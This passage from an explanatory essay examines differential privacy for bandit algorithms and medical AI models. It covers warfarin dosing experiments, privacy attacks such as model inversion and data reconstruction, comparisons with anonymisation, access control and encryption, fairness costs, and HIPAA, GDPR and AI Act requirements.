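Researchers have also used the warfarin data to test bandit algorithms. According to *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (2019), Bastani and Bayati treated the choice of a starting dose as a bandit problem in 2015. The arms are ranges of doses, and the context is the patient's medical, personal and genetic information. The algorithm goes through the records one at a time, chooses a range for each patient, and learns whether the patient's stable dose falls within it.

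The difficulty of this test depends on where the researchers draw the boundaries between dose ranges. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm for High-Dimensional Contextual Linear Bandit* (2021) describes data on 5,528 patients, which Bastani and Bayati had divided into three ranges. One range contained 54% of the patients and another only 13%, so an algorithm that always chose the largest group would be right for 54% of patients. The 2021 paper instead uses four ranges with nearly equal numbers of patients, so a "doctor" who always prescribes the most common one is right for only 27.9% of them.

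Xiao (2019), in *Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits*, found that all the bandit algorithms tested did better than a fixed dose, and some matched a standard clinical formula for choosing a starting dose. Huang, Downs and Rahmani (2024), in *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit*, learned a dosing rule entirely from past records because experimenting on new patients raised safety concerns. Their rule outperformed baseline methods that did not use genotypes.

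If doses are scored only by whether they fall in the right range, a slight underdose and a dangerous overdose count as equal mistakes. The simulated trial by Fredrikson and colleagues is a better guide to harm because it estimates each dose's risk of stroke, bleeding and death. Researchers could run a private bandit algorithm through the same simulation, using each patient's result to help choose the next patient's dose.

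The bandit version also discards information that a real clinic would have. If Anna starts on too low a dose, her doctors keep adjusting it until they find the right one, and they then know which starting range would have suited her. A real dosing system could learn from every patient's stable dose, so it would not need to explore by trying doubtful doses, as a bandit algorithm does. It would still need privacy noise if its later recommendations had to hide earlier patients' results.

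### What changes when the algorithm keeps learning

The noise in the fixed private model stays the same until somebody fits a new model. If an unlucky draw makes the predicted doses too high for older patients, every older patient until then starts on too high a dose. The patients whose records the noise protects already have stable doses, so the noise harms only later patients.

An algorithm that learns during treatment can correct such an error as results accumulate, but it has the least data at the beginning. Suppose it keeps a separate success rate for each combination of three dose ranges and three versions of VKORC1, nine in all. By the earlier estimate, at ε = 0.1 each rate needs about 800 patients before the privacy noise falls to the level of the sampling error, or about 7,200 in total, which is more than the whole warfarin dataset. At ε = 1, the total would be about 72. A regression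 that shares information between the groups might need fewer, but the first patients would still bear most of the risk.

More accurate dosing later does not help a patient who had a stroke in the first month. Clinic visits give these early patients some protection, because doctors respond to each patient's own INR, which needs no added noise. The simulated trials suggest that this protection is not enough when the starting dose is badly wrong.

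Model inversion also becomes easier as the algorithm learns, because its improved doses follow patients' genotypes more closely. The private models of Wu and colleagues likewise became easier to invert with more data. Even under joint DP, a pharmacist who knows Anna's dose could guess her genotype.

A hospital could avoid much of the early harm by starting with a model fitted to the consortium's public records. Those records need no further protection, so the first patients' doses would be calculated without privacy noise. The algorithm could then learn from new patients in large batches and change its recommendations only when the private results were precise enough to improve on the public model.

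## Formal guarantees compared with anonymisation, access control and encryption

Hospitals and websites protect personal data by removing names, restricting access and encrypting files. These measures add no noise, so they don't make doses or recommendations less accurate. But they don't stop a bandit algorithm's choices from revealing the data behind them, which is the main reason to use differential privacy despite the accuracy lost to noise.

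### Removing names

Anonymisation removes or blurs the details that link a record to a person, such as names, addresses and dates of birth. It is easy to apply, and it works against someone who sees the data but isn't looking for a particular person. It fails when an attacker can match the remaining details to facts about someone they know.

Anonymisation does little to stop the leak from adaptive choices. In the six-patient play-the-winner trial described earlier, the published list contained no names, but readers could still infer five of the six outcomes. To learn Anna's outcome, they only had to know that she was the second patient to join. The sponsor could hide the order by shuffling the list before publication, but then nobody outside the trial could check that it followed its protocol or correct for time trends. Staff who watched the treatments arrive would still know the order.

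In *Beyond Random Noise*, Galozy, Alawadi and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of anonymising data that personalised recommenders share. In their simulation, each user has their own Thompson sampling algorithm, which tries to recommend something that suits the user's current activity. The algorithm cannot observe the activity (researchers call this a latent bandit), so it guesses from past rewards and from a table showing how often the user moves from one activity to another. New users have no table, so a server gives them one based on existing users with similar profiles.

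The attacker poses as a series of new users with invented profiles and collects the tables. If the attacker already knows some cells of Anna's table, perhaps from her posts, the best match among the collected tables is probably hers, and its other cells reveal the rest of her routine.

The tables came from real data collected by home sensors that distinguished 41 activities, a sports app with 39 kinds of exercise, and Fitbit trackers with four levels of intensity. Galozy and colleagues simulated the rewards. They compared adding Laplace noise to each person's table, compressing the table, and averaging the tables of similar users.

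Adding noise to individual tables caused high regret for the protection it provided, and compression was worse. Averages over groups of similar users did better, especially with some noise added. On the home-sensor data, seven group averages without noise gave recommendations about as good as those from the most similar user's exact table, while making people much harder to identify. No method was best at every level of protection.

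These results are not evidence against differential privacy. The study uses "ε" for the variance of the noise, not for a privacy budget, so none of the noise levels corresponds to a stated guarantee. The noisy group average, which did best, resembles global DP, while adding noise to each person's table resembles local DP, which loses more accuracy for the same guarantee.

Averages without noise also protect people less than the study implies. The study treats a match with a group of five as a 20% chance of identifying the person, but an attacker who knows four of the five tables can subtract them from the total and recover the fifth exactly.

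The simulated attacker was also unsophisticated. It counted a cell as a match only if the values differed by less than 0.001, so even slight noise could defeat it. In the main Fitbit test, it started with 14 of the 16 cells, which left only two to discover. It attacked the shared tables, so the study does not measure what the recommendations reveal.

Training a model on anonymised records can harm the people who contributed them even without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, sometimes even after the patient's health has changed. If Anna's old X-rays showed healthy lungs, the model might miss a later pneumonia because it associates features of her chest with healthy lungs. Removing her name from the old X-rays would not prevent this. Differential privacy limits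 the harm if the guarantee covers all of her records, because it bounds their effect on every prediction, including those about her.

### Limiting who can look

Access control decides who may see the data, the model and the results. It can be very effective for a fixed medical model, because a membership attack needs the model's predictions, and the warfarin attack needed both the model and the patient's dose. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) reports that the researchers who ran the membership tests on medical models recommend strict access control. Unlike differential privacy, however, access control gives patients no statistical guarantee, because a login system puts no mathematical bound on what an authorised user can infer. In Physics World, Knolle nevertheless describes limited access and differential privacy as alternative ways to provide such a guarantee.

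In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) note that patients often do not mind doctors or researchers seeing their data, but worry more about companies that could link it to other records, raise their insurance premiums or target them with advertisements. The paper suggests stricter rules for releasing data to for-profit companies, which would let hospitals and researchers keep using accurate data.

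This approach suits many clinical trials. In a blinded trial, a central computer can choose the treatment and a pharmacy can supply it in coded bottles, so neither the patient nor the doctor knows what it is. This keeps the allocation sequence secret while the trial runs, without adding noise. The protection depends on the few people who hold the codes, and researchers cannot blind every treatment. For example, a doctor can see whether a baby is connected to an ECMO machine. The sponsor must also eventually show regulators the results, and outside scientists cannot check a trial whose records they never see.

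Access control suits a public website much less well, because the site exists to show its recommendations to everyone. The site could limit how often each account loads the page. But the attacker described earlier needed only 2,000 page loads to measure a small change in a Thompson sampling algorithm, and could make them in one day with 40 accounts if the limit were 50 loads per account per day.

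Differential privacy depends on access control. Global DP does not protect against someone who steals the database of raw outcomes, and joint DP relies on someone keeping each patient's own treatment confidential.

### Encrypting the data or leaving it where it is

Ordinary encryption protects stored files and messages. Homomorphic encryption also lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Researchers running a trial could use it to choose treatments on a server without revealing the outcomes to its operator.

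Suppose the hospital in the play-the-winner trial sends patient 2's encrypted outcome to the server and gets back an encrypted treatment choice. The hospital has to decrypt that choice, B, to treat patient 3, so anyone who sees the treatment can still infer that patient 2 did not recover. A correct encrypted calculation gives the same answer as an unencrypted one, so the choice reveals just as much as it would without encryption.

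Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, also point out that a diagnostic model's predictions reveal what it learned, even if encryption hid the training data. Encryption is also slow, and made Hannun and colleagues' bandit algorithm almost 500 times slower. Rahimian and colleagues add that many organisations lack the computing resources for it. They describe secure hardware, which isolates a calculation from the rest of the computer, as a faster option.

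In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model on their own patients' records and send only the changes in the model to a central server. This avoids building one large database that somebody could steal, but the changes themselves can reveal the records. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) tested a dishonest server that could choose the model's design and training settings. Without noise, the server recovered nearly every training image in three medical datasets. The attack was much weaker when each update combined a realistic number of images. With 3,328 images per update, the server recovered fewer than 5% of the images in the largest dataset.

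A bandit algorithm's updates contain little information, but they can be easy to interpret. If a clinic treats one patient this week and reports one recovery on treatment A, the report reveals that patient's outcome. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the total across all clinics. However, the next treatment still depends on that total, so observers can learn about patients' outcomes from the choice. Limiting what the choice reveals requires adding noise to the total or to the way the algorithm chooses treatments.

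### Turning ε into a risk

Anyone who adds that noise has to choose ε, and the number means little to a patient or an ethics committee. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, translate it into an attacker's chance of success. They consider three attacks:

- re-identification, where the attacker finds a description that fits the target's record and no other, such as the only Colombian woman over 60 who speaks Mandarin
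- attribute inference, where the attacker guesses one fact, such as a diagnosis
- reconstruction, where the attacker recovers all or most of the record.

In each case, the attacker knows every record except the target's. Let b be the attacker's best chance of success without seeing the private output. Kulynych and colleagues proved that the chance after seeing it is at most

1 − f(b).

The function f describes the best possible membership test. If a test wrongly flags a share b of the people not in the data, it misses at least a share f(b) of the people in the data. This curve describes the noise more fully than a single pair of ε and δ.

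Different methods can give very different limits on the privacy risk of the same data release. For the state-level figures from the 2020 US Census, ε = 10.6 and δ = 1 in 10 billion. Under the standard calculation from those two numbers, an attacker's chance of guessing someone's attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. A more detailed earlier method lowers that limit to 73 points, and the new method lowers it to 52.

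The actual rise depends on what the attacker already knew. The table shows the limits for Gaussian noise with the same maximum rise of 52 points.

| Chance of success before | Highest chance after |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 24% | 76% |

For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues report a rise of less than 0.001 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with their maximum of 52 points. Because the curve 1 − f(b) can bend in only one direction, the limit must allow a rise of at least 0.005 points, and with Gaussian noise it allows about one point. A one-point rise would make the attacker's guess about 100 times as likely to be right.

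An organisation can also make a guarantee look stronger by assuming an attacker who knows little. Suppose a marketer knows only that 1% of people have HIV, while a journalist knows enough about a particular patient to start at 10%. With the noise in the table, the marketer's chance can rise to 18% and the journalist's to 55%. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this manipulation and recommend the worst-case figure for high-risk releases.

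Their method lets designers add about 20% less noise for the same risk. In one test, this raised the accuracy of a model that classified the sentiment of short texts from 52% to 70%. Bandit algorithms that protect each reward with one draw of Laplace noise would gain less, because ε already describes that noise well. At ε = 1, an observer who initially sees a 50% chance of a particular patient outcome would guess correctly at most 70% of the time on average, compared with the 73% limit used so far.

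For such an algorithm, a sponsor can choose ε based on the acceptable risk. If a 50% suspicion should never rise above 60%, ε must be at most ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. In the earlier example of treatments that cure 70% and 50% of patients, privacy at that ε barely increases the theoretical minimum trial size, although existing algorithms need more patients than that minimum.

The chosen ε has to cover the whole run. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that keeps learning after deployment uses more of the privacy budget with each update. A bandit algorithm can avoid this by using each person's data in only one update, as the episode-based methods do, provided nobody comes back.

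### Patients who are unlike the others

The same noise distorts results more for small groups, as the earlier example of a rare genotype showed. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) describes this as a natural result of the smaller sample.

Neural networks have a further problem because private training limits how much any one record can contribute to each small training step before adding noise. The limit removes more of what the model could learn from unusual patients, whose records often contribute the most.

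In 2020, Suriyakumar and colleagues found severe losses in accuracy, which they measured by AUC (0.5 is chance). The losses were worst on tasks with few positive cases.

| Task | Without privacy | With strong privacy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in intensive care longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

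The first two rows are for logistic regression. About half of the patients stayed longer than three days, but few died. The X-ray dataset was the largest, with 112,120 images, and its model became useless.

Standard fairness tests showed no significant gap between Black and white patients, probably because the private models were so inaccurate for everyone. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each group's records helped the model predict deaths. For predictions about Black patients, other Black patients' records helped most when the model was trained without privacy, but white patients' records helped most when it was trained with strong privacy. This is weak evidence of a general shift because the averages varied so much between patients.

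Later results are better. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained a small network without differential privacy on 210,652 X-rays from another dataset, then trained it on 153,502 chest X-rays. On 39,809 test X-rays, the AUC fell from 0.90 without differential privacy to 0.87 at ε = 7.9 and 0.83 at ε = 0.29. The guarantee does not cover patients in the pretraining data, and it protects each image rather than each patient.

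In this study, the loss of accuracy for a diagnosis had almost no correlation with the number of examples (0.06). The diagnoses that were hardest without privacy tended to lose the most. Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, yet the model did best on them, probably because their X-rays are easier to read. But the comparison covers only eight findings, and the least common one appeared in about 6.5% of the test images, so it does not show what would happen to a patient with a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

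Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that accuracy was often clinically acceptable at an ε of about 10 but fell substantially at about 1, especially with small or varied datasets. In one study of skin images, accuracy dropped from 69% to 43% at ε = 3. Only five of the studies explicitly examined whether privacy affected some groups more than others.

The patients who may lose the most accuracy can also need the most privacy protection. Knolle and colleagues found that membership attacks worked best on under-represented groups, and Askari and Golnari found that more atypical patients were at greater risk. Askari and Golnari also found that removing demographic information narrowed the gap between age groups in missed disease but did not reduce the privacy leak, so one remedy may not fix both problems.

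Suriyakumar and colleagues reject a proposal to give unusual patients less privacy so that the model can learn more from them. For example, Black mothers in the United States are about three times as likely as white mothers to die in childbirth. They argue that these patients should not have to choose between a model that might reveal a past abortion and one that gives them worse care. They instead suggest measuring each patient's actual privacy loss, so that the training limit can be looser where the worst-case calculation is too cautious.

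Alternatively, a bandit algorithm can keep adapting for large groups and use the coin-toss design described earlier only for groups that are too small.

### Whether a weak guarantee is better than none

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals should use differential privacy even when they can use only a very large ε. They measured the accuracy of private models and then ran the dishonest-server attack. They also calculated the share of images that an all-powerful attacker, who already has the target images, could match to the training data. The accuracy scores below are out of 100. The score for liver scans measures how well the model outlined tumours.

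| Dataset | ε | Accuracy score | Worst-case risk | Images recovered in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, 1.3 million scans | 32 | 70.0 | 13% | None |
| | 10^12 | 70.8 | 100% | None |
| | No privacy | 71.8 | 100% | All |
| HAM10000, 10,000 skin images | 20 | 42.8 | 22% | None |
| | 10^9 | 52.0 | 100% | None |
| | No privacy | 51.7 | 100% | All |
| MSD Liver, 131 CT scans | 20 | 5.6 | 74% | None |
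| | 10^9 | 29.7 | 100% | None |
| | No privacy | 28.4 | 100% | All |

Adding a very small amount of noise stopped the attack and barely reduced accuracy. Ziller and colleagues therefore call it "negligent" to train medical models on sensitive data without any differential privacy. They consider the usual worst case, in which the attacker already has the images, unrealistic because such an attacker has little reason to attack the model.

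Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider even an ε between 8 and 32 meaningless, and that the field has rejected values like a billion altogether. At ε = 10^9, the inequality that defines differential privacy rules out practically nothing. The last column shows protection against only one attack, and a better attack could succeed. Ziller and colleagues accept this and warn readers not to treat their results as permission to use any ε.

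For medical images, there is a good case for adding a little noise, as long as nobody presents it as a strong guarantee. An image contains millions of bits, and a small disturbance can be enough to stop an attacker from reconstructing it. But a patient's outcome in a simple trial is a single bit. At ε = 20, the Laplace noise added to a count of recoveries has an average size of 0.05. If the program records 41.03, anyone who sees that number can round it to 41, and rounding gives the true count more than 99.99% of the time. A very large ε therefore gives almost no protection to the outcomes in a bandit trial, even though it might protect an X-ray.

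### What the rules require

Neither the US health privacy law, HIPAA, nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires differential privacy. HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates, or have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The expert could use differential privacy to support that judgement.

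The first method fits adaptive trials badly. An observer needs Anna's place in the sequence to infer her outcome, and the method removes the date she joined but not necessarily that place.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The regulation stops applying only when data are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities advised organisations to check whether someone could single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer facts about them. The GDPR generally still protects coded records if someone can reconnect them to names. Ziller and colleagues write that privacy laws such as the GDPR treat the removal of identifiers as sufficient, but that better describes HIPAA's first method. A small ε can help show that a release is anonymous,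 but the GDPR does not specify a value.

The EU's AI Act treats many medical uses of AI as high-risk and requires developers to manage the risks. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues consider differential privacy well suited to this because it quantifies the risk, but the Act does not prescribe a method.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide in 2025, SP 800-226, on how to evaluate an organisation's claim to provide differential privacy, including what counts as one person's data and who can see the raw records. The guide is voluntary.
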